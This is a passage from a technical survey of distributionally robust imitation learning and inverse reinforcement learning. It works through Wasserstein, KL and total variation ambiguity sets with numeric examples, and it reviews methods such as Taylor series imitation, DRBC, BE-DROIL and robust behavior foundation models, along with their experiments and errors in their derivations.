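| 0.5 | 5.96 | 5.16 | 6.48 | 5.76 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 5.10 | 6.53 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 5.97 | 5.17 | 6.51 | 5.74 |
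| 3 | 6.03 | 5.15 | 6.45 | 5.77 |

The robust estimator is better on both measures this time. At a variance of 1, it reduces the average error by 15% and the worst-case error by 12%. But the errors of both methods hardly change when the noise variance increases sixfold, which suggests that something other than noise causes most of the error. One possible cause is that two of the three test utilities, β(1)β(2) and √β(1) · β(2), are not concave, although the theory assumes that they are. The robust estimator may do better because it is less sensitive to that mismatch, but testing this would require an experiment without noise.

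## Wasserstein balls around trajectories

A driver's actions affect the situations she faces next, so the natural unit of data is the whole trajectory, not the separate decisions that inverse optimization usually considers. Ten recorded drives of 150 steps each contain 1,500 states, but the nominal distribution over trajectories has only ten points. The modeler also has to choose how to measure the distance between two trajectories.

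### Which deviations count as small

Suppose a driver's sideways position, measured once a second, is 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 meters, because she changes lanes between the third and fourth measurements. Compare two alternatives:

- a late lane change: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3
- a constant drift: 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 3.6, 3.6, 3.6

| Distance from the recorded trajectory | Late lane change | Constant drift |
|---|---|---|
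| Sum of the deviations | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Largest deviation | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Time-warped | 0 | 3.6 |

The time-warped distance lets either trajectory pause, so one position can pair with several consecutive positions in the other. The distance is the smallest total gap between paired positions that any such pairing gives.

Under the largest-deviation distance, an adversary with a radius of 1 can replace the recorded trajectory entirely with the drifting one, but can put at most a third of the probability on the late lane change. Under the time-warped distance, the late lane change is at distance zero from the recorded trajectory, so the adversary can put all the probability on it at any radius. The right distance depends on which errors the record might contain, such as constant drift from a badly mounted GPS receiver or timing errors from an unreliable clock. Time-warping ignores timing errors,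 but it also treats a driver who brakes a second late as identical to one who brakes on time.

Many imitation methods ignore the order of states. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "bag of states" view. It puts driving the example backward, from 3 to 0, at distance zero from the original. They describe two partial remedies: matching only states that occur at similar times, and comparing short windows instead of single states. Little work has extended these to long trajectories.

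The choice of units also affects the distance. A drone's state mixes meters with radians, and Euclidean distance treats an error of 0.1 meters as equal to a tilt of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* recommends rescaling such quantities first. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) learns the distance from how well the resulting controller performs, so the ball can be wider in some directions than in others.

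A modeler can also use a separate ball at each time step instead of comparing whole trajectories. This is easier to compute with, but it ignores how the steps connect. Suppose half of the recorded drivers stay at 0 for six seconds and the other half stay at 3. If they all changed lanes halfway through, each lane would still hold half of the drivers at every step, so the Wasserstein distance would be zero at every step. But each driver's path would differ from every recorded path by 9 in the summed distance.

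### Matching how the demonstrator reacts

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan use a separate ball at each step. Their method builds on Taylor series imitation learning, which Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *TaSIL* to fix a weakness of behavior cloning. Behavior cloning trains the learner to repeat the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. A small mistake then takes the learner off the recorded path, where it has no data and may make a bigger mistake.

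Suppose a car is x meters from the center of its lane, and the demonstrator moves it by −0.5x at each step. If the car is centered throughout the recording, the demonstrator never steers. A learner that never steers matches every recorded action, and so does a learner that moves the car by +0.1x. Now suppose a gust pushes the car 1 meter sideways. Four steps later, the demonstrator is 6 centimeters from the center, the first learner is still 1 meter away and the second is 1.46 meters away. The three policies have different slopes (−0.5, 0 and 0.1) but produce the same actions in the recorded states.

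Taylor series imitation learning therefore matches slopes as well as actions. In its first-order version, the loss for one demonstration is

largest over k of ‖π(x_k) − π\*(x_k)‖ + largest over k of ‖∂π(x_k) − ∂π\*(x_k)‖

where x_k is the demonstrated state at step k, π\* is the demonstrator's policy and ∂ is the derivative with respect to the state.

The guarantee requires a demonstrator that recovers from small disturbances. Pfrommer and colleagues treat the learner as the demonstrator with small perturbations added to its actions. If the two policies are close enough everywhere in a tube of width ε around the demonstrated path, the learner deviates from that path by at most ε. Matching the policies' slopes can keep them close throughout the tube using data from its center. If the demonstrator corrects small errors strongly enough, behavior cloning alone is enough.

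### A radius that comes from a controller

Copying the demonstrator's reactions does not protect the learner from wind or errors in its model of the dynamics. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning: Layered Control Architecture for Certifiable Autonomy* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2026) adds a second controller underneath the learned policy. The learned policy issues commands as if the known model were exact. The lower controller, presented in *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025), predicts the state from the known model and estimates the disturbance from the prediction error. It then smooths this estimate with a filter and applies the opposite input.

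The total error splits into two parts. Let x\*ₜ be the demonstrated state at time t, Xₜ the real one, and x′ₜ the state that the learned policy would reach if the known model were exact. By the triangle inequality,

E‖Xₜ − x\*ₜ‖ ≤ E‖x′ₜ − x\*ₜ‖ + E‖Xₜ − x′ₜ‖ ≤ ρ_policy + ρ_control

The first bound shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The second doesn't depend on n because the lower controller needs no training.

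ρ_control is a different kind of radius from those used for recorded choices. The designer computes it before deployment from limits on the disturbances and from how quickly the known system recovers. If those limits are correct, the controller keeps the true distribution of states inside the ball. A better controller makes the ball smaller, while more data does not. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) combines both kinds, with a certificate of this sort for the vehicle and a radius based on samples for its surroundings.

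The certificate limits the average error at each moment, which is weaker than limiting the largest error in each run. For example, if every run strays by 10ρ at one randomly chosen step out of ten and has no error at the others, the average error at each step is only ρ. Gahlawat and colleagues acknowledge that a bound on whole paths implies a bound at each moment, but not the reverse. Their combined bound also measures error relative to the recorded demonstrations, not new ones from the same demonstrator.

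The experiment tested the architecture on a simulated system with a four-dimensional state, using 20 demonstrations and 100 test runs. The learned policy worked well on the known system but became unstable when disturbances were added. With the lower controller, the error stayed bounded. Each of the four state variables had its own control input, so the controller could directly counteract any disturbance, which many robots cannot do.

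### Training inside the ball

In the layered architecture, the learned policy trains only on demonstrated states, although disturbances will take it to others. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan bring the ball into training. Around each demonstrated state x_k, they place every distribution of states within a 2-Wasserstein distance ρ_L, a version of the Wasserstein distance that squares the distances moved and takes the root of their average. Since the center is a single point, this is just the root-mean-square distance from x_k. The learner then minimizes

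the sum over j = 0, 1 of [largest over k and over ν in the ball around x_k of E‖∂ʲπ(y) − ∂ʲπ\*(y)‖], with y drawn from ν

where j = 0 compares the actions and j = 1 compares the slopes. With a radius of zero, this is the ordinary Taylor series loss.

The difficulty is that nobody recorded what the demonstrator would do at y. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan fill the gap with a straight-line approximation:

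π\*(y) ≈ π\*(x_k) + ∂π\*(x_k) · (y − x_k)

This limits how much the adversary can add. If the learner's policy is also close to a straight line inside the ball, the worst-case difference in actions is at most the action error at x_k plus ρ_L times the slope error. The ordinary loss already penalizes both errors, so the ball mostly puts more weight on the slope. It also adds a new penalty when the learner's slope changes within the ball, which pushes the learner toward straight-line reactions near the recorded path. That push is wrong if the demonstrator reacts more sharply to larger errors. A driver who corrects by −0.5x − x³ would move the car 1.5 meters back when it is 1 meter off, whereas the approximation assumes 0.5 meters.

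The radius is ρ_L = ρ + ρ_a, where ρ comes from the controller's certificate and ρ_a covers the random noise already in the known model. In calculating ρ_a, the proof bounds the squared distance but mistakenly uses that bound as the distance, so a root-mean-square error of 0.1 gives 0.01 instead of 0.1. Taking the square root of the bound corrects this.

A bigger problem is that the certificate depends on the learned policy, while training that policy requires the radius. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan leave this circularity to future work and choose the radius ρ_L empirically in their experiment, so the certificate only motivates using a ball.

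The method also adds a safety penalty, which tests whether the state after each demonstrated one could cross a limit, based on the average of the worst outcomes. With a 5% risk level and one limit, the adversary does the most damage by moving 5% of the probability a distance of ρ_L/√0.05, or 4.5 times the radius, and leaving the rest in place. With two limits, the formula divides the risk between them, which raises the required margin to 6.3 times the radius, or 13 centimeters for a radius of 2 centimeters.

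### The drone experiment

The demonstrator was a planner that flew a simulated 1-kilogram drone counterclockwise around a horizontal circle with a radius of 0.8 meters. The safe region was x ≤ 0.8 and y ≤ 0.8, so the circle touched both limits. The learner was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained for 1,000 iterations on 10 demonstrations of 150 points each.

To simulate errors in the model, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan added sine waves to the commanded position and heading. The horizontal waves had amplitudes of 2 to 2.5 centimeters and frequencies of 3 to 4 radians per second. They compared four cases:

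| Policy | Disturbances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Taylor series imitation | None | Followed the circle but entered the unsafe region |
| Ordinary Taylor series imitation | Present | Left the circle and entered the unsafe region |
| Ordinary, with the lower controller | Present | Stayed closer to the circle but still entered the unsafe region |
| Robust and safe, with the lower controller | Present | Followed the circle except near the limits, where it kept away |

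The third case shows that the lower controller helps, but the controller could not have removed the disturbances completely because its filter has a bandwidth of 5 radians per second. Even with a perfect estimate, 51% to 62% of a wave's amplitude would remain at these frequencies.

The fourth case gives little evidence about the effect of the ball of distributions used for imitation. It added the ball and the safety penalty to the policy at the same time, and the penalty alone could explain why the drone avoided the limits. An experiment with the penalty but without the ball would separate their effects. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan plot the trajectories but do not report error rates, violation rates, or the radius they chose.

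The experiment also shows that copying a flawed demonstration can be unsafe. The demonstrated circle left no room for error, and every policy trained only to imitate it entered the unsafe region. The drone avoided that region only after the designers stated the limits explicitly. If the commuter's planner had also only imitated her trips, each ball would be centered on a drive past the bakery.

Besides good demonstrations, these methods need the derivatives of the demonstrator's policy, which are available when the demonstrator is a computer program but not when it is a person. Pfrommer and colleagues approximate these derivatives with finite differences, but this requires finding out what the demonstrator would do in nearby states. The dynamics must also be mostly known, with reliable bounds on the unknown part.

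### No reward yet

All of these methods return a policy but no reward, so the learner cannot use the result to plan a different task. No published method appears to place a Wasserstein ball around demonstrated trajectories and infer a reward from the worst case. In the survey by Zhu and colleagues, the ambiguity sets surround transition models and human preference data. Snow and Krishnamurthy place a ball around a record of several periods and recover utilities, but in their setting a choice in one period does not affect the next.

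Wang, Song and Zha (2018) come close in *Learning to Optimize via Wasserstein Deep Inverse Optimal Control*. They assume that a user of an online service starts from a habitual trajectory τ⁰ and moves to the trajectory τ that minimizes

c(τ) + γ · d(τ⁰, τ)

where c is the user's cost and the distance d represents the effort of changing. This resembles the adversary's problem in the Wasserstein dual, which also charges a price per unit of distance. But here the user moves the trajectory to lower a cost, while the adversary moves it to raise a loss. Wang and colleagues then look for the cost function whose predicted trajectories are closest to the recorded ones, so they take the record at face value. So does the method in *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (2023), which minimizes a Wasserstein distance between the learner's trajectories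 and the demonstrator's.

The missing method is easy to write down for maximum entropy IRL, at least when actions have deterministic outcomes. The loss for a trajectory ζ is ln Z(θ) − θ · f(ζ), and the adversary can change only the feature totals f(ζ). Suppose the distance between two trajectories is the distance between their feature totals, and the adversary can move those totals freely. A radius of ε then adds ε times the length of θ to the loss. A tolerance of ε around the observed averages adds the same term in the feature-matching game, so this ball would offer nothing new.

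Other distances would lead to different rewards. In the lane example, suppose the only feature is sideways position, which adds up to 9 over the six measurements. With a radius of 0.6, the adversary can change this total by up to 0.6 under the summed distance and up to 3.6 under the largest-deviation distance. Under the time-warped distance, it can move the lane change earlier or later without adding any distance, so it can make the total any multiple of 3 from 3 to 15. The learner could then infer very little about which lane the driver prefers, however many times she repeated the drive.

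## KL and total variation sets over behavior and dynamics

Unlike Wasserstein balls, KL and total variation sets do not require choosing a distance between trajectories. Researchers have applied them to recorded behavior and, more often, to the environment's dynamics.

### How the KL adversary reweights the record

Suppose the record contains two distinct trajectories, which make up 90% and 10% of it. The learner imitates the first perfectly (loss 0) and the second badly (loss 1), so the expected loss is 0.10. An adversary who can choose any distribution P within KL radius ε of the recorded distribution P̂ will shift probability toward the second trajectory.

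To find out how much, we can replace the radius with a price τ, as in the Wasserstein dual. For a fixed τ, the adversary maximizes

Σ P(z) · ℓ(z) − τ · Σ P(z) · ln(P(z) / P̂(z))

Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives

P(z) = P̂(z) · exp(ℓ(z)/τ) / E_P̂[exp(ℓ/τ)]

Substituting this back leaves a problem with a single unknown:

worst-case loss = minimum over τ > 0 of { τε + τ ln E_P̂[exp(ℓ/τ)] }

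For a radius of 0.05, the best τ is 1.17. The second trajectory then gains a factor of exp(1/1.17) = 2.35 relative to the first, and its probability rises to 0.21. The worst-case loss is therefore also 0.21, about twice the ordinary loss.

*Distributionally Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (2023) gives a more general dual for f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the ratio P(z)/P̂(z). KL divergence corresponds to f(u) = u ln u and total variation to f(u) = ½|u − 1|.

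*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary, 2019) applies the KL version to a learner's own policy. In each state, the adversary replaces π(a | s) with probabilities proportional to π(a | s) · exp(−Q(s, a)/λ), where Q is the expected return after the action and λ plays the role of τ. This makes actions with low Q more likely, so the learner is cautious while its estimates of Q are poor. The radius shrinks as the learner visits a state more often. The method takes the reward as known rather than inferring it.

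We can also use a KL set to infer a reward. In the commuter example, a radius of 0.05 lets the adversary lower the share of short-route trips from 70% to 55%. With logarithmic loss, the learner's estimate of Δ falls from 0.85 to ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. At a radius of 0.087 or more, the adversary can reach an even split, so the estimate is zero. As with the Wasserstein ball, the estimate never becomes negative.

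### Behavior missing from the record

A KL set cannot include unrecorded behavior at any radius, because the exponential factor multiplies a recorded probability of zero. In the two-trajectory example, the adversary can put all the probability on the second trajectory once the radius reaches ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and increasing the radius further has no effect.

Suppose there is a third trajectory, a crash with a loss of 10, which nobody recorded. Under the KL set, the worst-case loss is still 0.21. If the crash is 2 units away from the first trajectory, a Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.05 lets the adversary move 2.5% of the probability to the crash, which raises the worst-case loss to at least 0.35.

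A total variation adversary moves probability ε from the outcomes with the lowest losses to the outcome with the highest. With a radius of ε = 0.05, the worst-case loss is 0.15 if only the recorded trajectories are possible and 0.60 if the crash is also possible. Calculating the second figure requires knowing that the crash is possible and how large its loss would be, and neither can be learned from a record without crashes.

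### When the demonstrator's dynamics differ

An adversary can also choose the dynamics, as in the games that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) traces the use of KL sets for this purpose to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

If the adversary can choose separately for each state and action, the game splits into many small problems like the one above, except that the adversary seeks low value instead of high loss. For example, if an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, an adversary with a KL radius of 0.05 can lower its expected value from 9 to 7.9. Total variation sets are just as easy to work with. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) points out that the worst case over such a set depends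 only on expectations under the nominal dynamics, so the learner never has to sample from the altered dynamics.

These methods assume that the reward is known. Viano and colleagues adapt the idea to IRL, for a learner that knows its own dynamics but not the demonstrator's. Their example is a single choice between an action that leads to a good state, worth 1 at every later step, and one that leads to a bad state, worth −1. The first action always works for the learner, but for the demonstrator it fails with probability δ and leads to the bad state.

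The demonstrator always takes the first action but still ends up in the bad state in a fraction δ of attempts. A learner can match these state visits only by deliberately taking the bad action with probability δ. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this lowers its return from 9 to 7.2.

In general, Viano and colleagues prove that the loss from such a mismatch is at most

γ · R_max · d / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and d is the largest ℓ₁ distance between the two sets of transition probabilities for any state and action. They call the bound tight and refer to this example, but here d is 0.2 and the bound is 18, ten times the actual loss of 1.8. It is much closer when accidents can happen at every step. If the demonstrator starts in the good state and has a 1% risk of falling into the bad one at each step, the bound is 1.8 and the learner loses 1.65.

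Their robust method adds an opponent to the training. At each step, with probability 1 − α, the opponent takes control and makes the worst available move. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

1. Compute how often the learner and opponent together visit each state.
2. Adjust the reward of each state to bring these visits closer to the demonstrator's, as in maximum entropy IRL.
3. Solve the game between the learner and the opponent for the new reward.

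In the example, an opponent with 1 − α = δ causes exactly the recorded accidents. The learner no longer has to account for them in its own policy, so it always takes the good action and loses nothing when the opponent is removed after training.

The opponent represents a set of altered dynamics only approximately. Viano and colleagues describe the set as an ℓ₁ ball, which is true only when the learner's transitions are deterministic. If a maneuver succeeds 10% of the time, a ball with a total variation radius of 0.1 includes dynamics under which it never succeeds, while mixing in other dynamics 10% of the time still leaves a 9% chance of success. The opponent is also limited to moves the learner could make, such as steering into a ditch, so it can't model changes to the environment such as ice on the road.

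As with the exact moment set, there may be no policy that matches the record. For instance, the demonstrator may have reached a state on 95% of attempts, while the learner's best action reaches it 90% of the time. Viano and colleagues give a condition on the rank of a matrix that is supposed to detect this, but it allows negative action probabilities. If a second action reaches the state 50% of the time, the condition accepts a "policy" that takes the first action with probability 112.5% and the second with probability −12.5%.

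The general guarantee for the robust method is also weaker than for the ordinary one. With γ = 0.9 and the recommended opponent strength of d/2, the bound more than doubles. The argument for the robust method therefore depends on the example and the experiments.

The main experiments used four gridworlds and a grid with colored objects. Each move had a chance of sending the agent to a random cell, ranging from 0% to 20% for the demonstrator and from 0% to 10% for the learner. Ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL got worse as the mismatch between these noise levels grew, while the robust method stayed closer to a policy optimized for the true reward. When the demonstrator's environment had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse. With an opponent that was too weak, its performance again declined steadily as the mismatch grew, and an opponent that was too strong reduced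 performance slightly.

The main plots show the robust method's results at the best of four values of α, from 0.8 to 0.95. The ordinary method had no similar parameter to tune, so the plots show how well the robust method works when someone already has a good guess of the size of the mismatch.

### Acting in an environment nobody recorded

A learner may also have recordings from one environment and have to act in another that nobody has described. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Behavioral Cloning for Robust Imitation Learning*, address this with a method called DRBC. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* develops it further under the name BE-DROIL. Both start from the problem

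minimize over π the largest value, over T in 𝒯, of E[L(π(· | s), π_D(· | s))] when s follows d_T

Here π_D is the demonstrator's policy, d_T is the distribution of states that this policy visits under dynamics T, and 𝒯 contains all dynamics within total variation distance κ of the recorded dynamics for every state and action.

In BE-DROIL and DRBC, the adversary changes the dynamics while the demonstrator's policy stays fixed. BE-DROIL is unrelated to the 2021 method of Bashiri and colleagues, also called DROIL, in which the adversary chooses the demonstrator's policy.

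The adversary can change which states the demonstrator reaches, but not what she would do in them. If the commuter's usual streets flood, the learner trains to copy her at junctions she rarely reaches, including her route past the bakery if she still takes it. The objective also assumes that people don't adapt to changed dynamics. A driver would brake earlier on ice, but the learner trains to brake as she did on a dry road.

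Viano and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a learner should not imitate actions across different dynamics, because the same goal may require different actions. They infer a reward that depends only on states, and the learner uses it to work out its own actions. DRBC and BE-DROIL return no reward, so they avoid the ambiguity of reward inference but cannot use a reward to replan for new dynamics.

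### From transition probabilities to visits

The adversary's choice of T affects the objective only through the states the demonstrator visits. If we know how far a small change in T can shift those visits, we can let the adversary choose the visits directly.

Suppose the demonstrator follows the same policy under the recorded dynamics and under altered ones. We can pair up the two runs so that they stay together as often as possible. At each transition they separate with probability at most κ, so after t transitions they have separated with probability at most tκ. Rescaled to sum to 1, the occupancy measure gives time t a weight of (1 − γ)γᵗ. The two state distributions therefore differ in total variation by at most

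Σₜ (1 − γ)γᵗ · tκ = γκ / (1 − γ)

If we also record the next state, each observation includes one more transition, so t becomes t + 1 and the bound becomes

Σₜ (1 − γ)γᵗ · (t + 1)κ = κ / (1 − γ)

BE-DROIL uses this second bound as the radius ε of a ball around the recorded occupancy measure. With γ = 0.9, changing the dynamics by up to 1% gives an occupancy radius of 10%. The ball contains every occupancy measure that the altered dynamics can produce, so the worst case over the ball is at least as bad as the worst case over those dynamics. It also contains many occupancy measures that those dynamics cannot produce. At γ = 0.99, the same 1% gives a radius of 100%, and the ball contains every possible occupancy measure.

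*Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* criticizes DRBC for letting its adversary use visit distributions that no dynamics could produce. For example, the adversary could put 10% of the visits at an icy junction even if the demonstrator never takes a road that leads there.

### Triplets, flow and weights

BE-DROIL prevents this with a flow constraint. With ordinary occupancy measures over states and actions, the constraint would contain the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which are unknown here. BE-DROIL therefore uses triplets. Let d(s, a, s′) be the discounted share of steps on which the demonstrator is in state s, takes action a and lands in state s′. The constraint then becomes

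Σ d(s, a, s′) over s′ = π_D(a | s) · [(1 − γ)μ(s) + γ · Σ d(s̃, ã, s) over s̃ and ã]

where μ is the distribution of starting states. This is the usual flow condition for occupancy measures, with the demonstrator's policy fixing the share of visits to s that leaves with action a. T no longer appears because d already includes the next state. To increase the visits to the icy junction, the adversary must now also increase the transitions that lead into it.

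The learner has no samples from the altered dynamics, so BE-DROIL expresses the adversary's choice as weights on the recorded triplets, w = d/d°, where d° is the recorded occupancy measure. It attaches a multiplier τ to the radius and a multiplier Q(s, a) to each flow constraint. For a fixed learner policy, the worst-case problem becomes

minimize over Q and τ ≥ 0 the largest value, over w ≥ 0, of (1 − γ)E[Q(s₀, a₀)] + τε + E_d°[w · e − τ f(w)]

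where the first expectation is over the demonstrator's first state and action, f defines the divergence, and

e(s, a, s′) = L(s) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)] − Q(s, a)

with a′ drawn from the demonstrator's policy. L(s) is the learner's imitation loss in state s, and Q acts as a forecast of the imitation loss still to come. A triplet has a high e if the learner imitates badly in s or if the transition leads somewhere unusually bad for imitation. The adversary therefore also puts weight on transitions that carry the demonstrator toward the learner's weak spots.

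Each weight appears in its own separate term. Setting the derivative of w · e − τ f(w) to zero gives

w = (f′)⁻¹(e/τ)

or zero if this is negative. For KL divergence it is exp(e/τ − 1), the same exponential reweighting as before. (The paper's table has exp(e/τ) − 1, which looks like a misprint because it can be negative.) Training alternates between updating Q and τ and updating the policy to minimize the weighted imitation loss.

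The paper's equation 12 has another mistake. It puts the radius in front of f(w), where the derivation clearly gives the multiplier τ. When the radius constraint binds, the correct formula gives adversarial weights whose divergence equals the radius. Code that uses the printed formula would generally produce different weights.

The occupancy bound does not provide a radius for a KL set. A small change in total variation can mean an infinite KL divergence, as in the last row of the bus example. BE-DROIL instead uses a smooth approximation to total variation, f(u) = ½ ln cosh(u − 1), which never exceeds the original and so satisfies the same bound. The approximation gives

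w = 1 + artanh(2e/τ)

which is finite only while e is below τ/2.

But the weights still apply only to recorded triplets, so this version of total variation, unlike the original, cannot move probability to unrecorded transitions.

### Tests on simulated robots

*Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* compares BE-DROIL with DRBC and ordinary behavior cloning on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, with between 2,000 and 8,000 samples per robot. The tests changed properties such as gravity, joint stiffness, damping and the range of the motors, and measured the average return over 100 runs.

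| Robot | Behavior cloning | DRBC | BE-DROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Fell over even under moderate changes | Declined steadily | Declined gradually under extreme changes |
| Ant | Lost its gait | Declined moderately | Stayed nearly constant |
| Walker2d | Often collapsed | Declined gradually | Declined mildly |
| HalfCheetah | Dropped sharply | More stable than behavior cloning | Best under stiffness changes, steeper declines under damping and friction |

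The paper attributes the weaker HalfCheetah results to tuning. DRBC had a separate radius and learning rate for each robot, while BE-DROIL used one configuration, tuned on Ant, for all four. Preliminary retuning largely closed the gap. This explanation is plausible, and the fixed configuration makes the other three results more impressive. But the paper lists only DRBC's radii, which range from 0.2 to 0.6, so readers can't tell how large a change in the dynamics BE-DROIL was meant to cover.

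The tested changes were almost certainly outside the set. MuJoCo's transitions are deterministic, so each state and action lead to exactly one next state. If gravity increases by 10%, nearly every next state changes slightly, and the total variation distance between two deterministic transitions with different outcomes is 1. Any radius below 1 therefore excludes the new dynamics, even if the robot's foot lands only a millimeter from where it landed before. Reweighting the recorded triplets can't represent these new transitions either.

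BE-DROIL's better performance must then come from something other than its worst-case guarantee. The adversary makes the learner concentrate on recorded states that the learner imitates badly, or that lead to such states. Smaller errors there probably make the learner less likely to lose its balance when conditions change. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* addresses a similar problem under unchanged dynamics, where the learner visits different states from the demonstrator or the recorded data overrepresent some states.

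### Robustness added to a pretrained model

DRBC and BE-DROIL train a new policy for every task. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) instead starts from a behavior foundation model, which learns a large family of policies from exploratory data before anyone specifies a task. A vector of 50 numbers selects one policy from the family. To imitate a demonstrator, the learner only has to find the vector whose policy best matches the recorded actions. The method adds the adversary to this search and leaves the pretraining unchanged.

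They propose two versions. RBFM-Heavy uses BE-DROIL's triplets and flow constraint. RBFM-Light drops both and lets the adversary choose any distribution over recorded states within a total variation radius ε. Its worst-case loss is

(1 − ε) · (average loss over the worst 1 − ε of the record) + ε · (largest loss in the record)

The largest loss covers only recorded states, since nobody knows what the demonstrator would have done elsewhere. In practice, the algorithm uses the largest loss in the current batch of 512 samples. With the chosen radius of 0.8, the worst sample in each batch gets four fifths of the weight.

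The experiments used ExORL, a collection of exploratory data for simulated robots. They covered twelve tasks across a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a cheetah, with four demonstrated trajectories per task. Agrawal and colleagues then changed gravity, mass, friction, motor strength and other properties. As the changes grew more severe, both robust versions increasingly outperformed the ordinary method of finding the vector. RBFM-Heavy usually did best and RBFM-Light came second. All the methods failed when the motors' range became too small.

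These results depended on the amount of pretraining data. On the walker's flip task, no method was clearly better with 100,000 recorded transitions, and a consistent difference appeared only with 1 million.

On the walker with added body mass, the robust versions also outperformed DRBC and BE-DROIL at every level. This comparison favors the foundation model, which had a million exploratory transitions that the other two methods lacked. A pretrained behavior foundation model also generated the demonstrations, so the learner's policy family was probably well suited to reproducing them. The comparison with the ordinary foundation-model method is fairer because both methods used the same pretrained model and demonstrations.

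The difference in computing time per task is large.

| Method | What the adversary can change | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| DRBC | State visits | 5 h 23 min |
| BE-DROIL | Transitions, subject to flow | 6 h 10 min |
| Ordinary foundation model | Nothing | 1 min |
| RBFM-Light | State visits | 5 min |
| RBFM-Heavy | Transitions, subject to flow | 10 min |

Pretraining took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, so BE-DROIL is faster overall for a single task. From the third task onward, RBFM-Heavy takes less total time.

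Agrawal and colleagues tested how sensitive RBFM-Heavy is to the radius, using values from 0.2 to 1.0 on one task in which the four-legged robot jumps from increasingly soft ground. With small radii, returns were slightly higher on normal ground but fell sharply on soft ground. With large radii, they declined more gradually. The researchers judged 0.8 the best compromise and used it in all their experiments.

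A radius of 0.8 allows every reweighting of the record, so only the flow constraint restricts the adversary. For the smoothed total variation, f(w) is at most f(0) + w/2, and the weights average 1, so the divergence cannot exceed ½ ln cosh(1) + ½ = 0.72. The exact worst case is therefore the same at 0.8 and 1.0, and any real difference in performance between them must come from training, where the radius still affects, for instance, how quickly τ falls.

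## What the guarantees say and how the radius is set

Agrawal and colleagues chose a radius of 0.8 by trying several values on one task. Another way is to use statistical theory to make the ambiguity set just large enough to contain the true distribution with a known probability. The worst-case loss then comes with a guarantee, if the guarantee's assumptions hold.

### The coverage argument

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, give the standard version of the argument:

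1. The n recorded demonstrations are independent draws from one distribution P.
2. The radius is large enough that the ball around the record contains P with probability at least 1 − β.
3. If the ball contains P, the expected loss under P is at most the largest expected loss over the ball.

So with probability at least 1 − β, the learner's expected loss on new draws from P is at most the minimized worst-case loss, which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call a certificate. Step 3 holds for every reward or policy at once, so the learner can use the same demonstrations to choose among them. The average recorded loss does not give such a bound, because the candidate with the lowest average has it partly by chance.

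The probability is over repeated collections of data. If β is 5% and a thousand learners each record their own demonstrations, about 950 or more should get a valid certificate, but no learner can tell whether its own certificate is valid.

Step 2 can fail at any radius if the set has the wrong shape. For example, if the demonstrations include a continuous quantity such as speed, a KL ball contains only reweightings of the recorded speeds, so it contains the true distribution with probability zero.

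Step 3 can fail if the algorithm searching for the worst case stops at a local maximum, because the loss it returns is then too low and the certificate may be invalid. Using an upper bound, such as the empirical loss plus εL, avoids this problem. The certificate also applies only to the loss the learner optimized, so a bound on suboptimality under the inferred reward does not bound regret under the true reward.

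### A radius for two routes

For the commuter, P comes down to a single number p, her long-run share of trips on the short route. The record gives an estimate p̂. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for ε gives the radius

ε = √(ln(2/β) / (2n))

At 95% confidence, ln(2/β) = ln 40 ≈ 3.69. If the two routes are one unit apart, the same radius works for both total variation and Wasserstein balls. The table is for an observed share of 70% throughout and a learner that uses the Boltzmann-rational model with logarithmic loss.

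| Trips | Radius | Shares in the set | Inferred Δ | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 27% to 100% | 0 | 0.693 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 56% to 84% | 0.26 | 0.685 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 68.6% to 71.4% | 0.78 | 0.622 |

With 10 trips, the certificate is ln 2, the loss of a learner that ignores the record and assigns the two routes equal probability. The learner can't infer a preference until it has 47 trips, when the set first excludes an even split. Part of this caution comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold for every p and every n. The usual normal approximation gives a radius of 0.09 for 100 trips and a 70% share.

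A set of transition probabilities needs a wider margin, because it has to cover the truth for every state and action at once. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, give the standard ℓ₁ radius for S states and A actions as

√((2/n) · ln(SA · 2^S / β))

where n is the number of observations of the state and action in question. With 4 actions and 100 observations of each pair, the radius at 95% confidence is 0.52 for 10 states and 1.25 for 100 states. The largest possible ℓ₁ distance is 2, so the second set excludes little.

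### Many trips by one person

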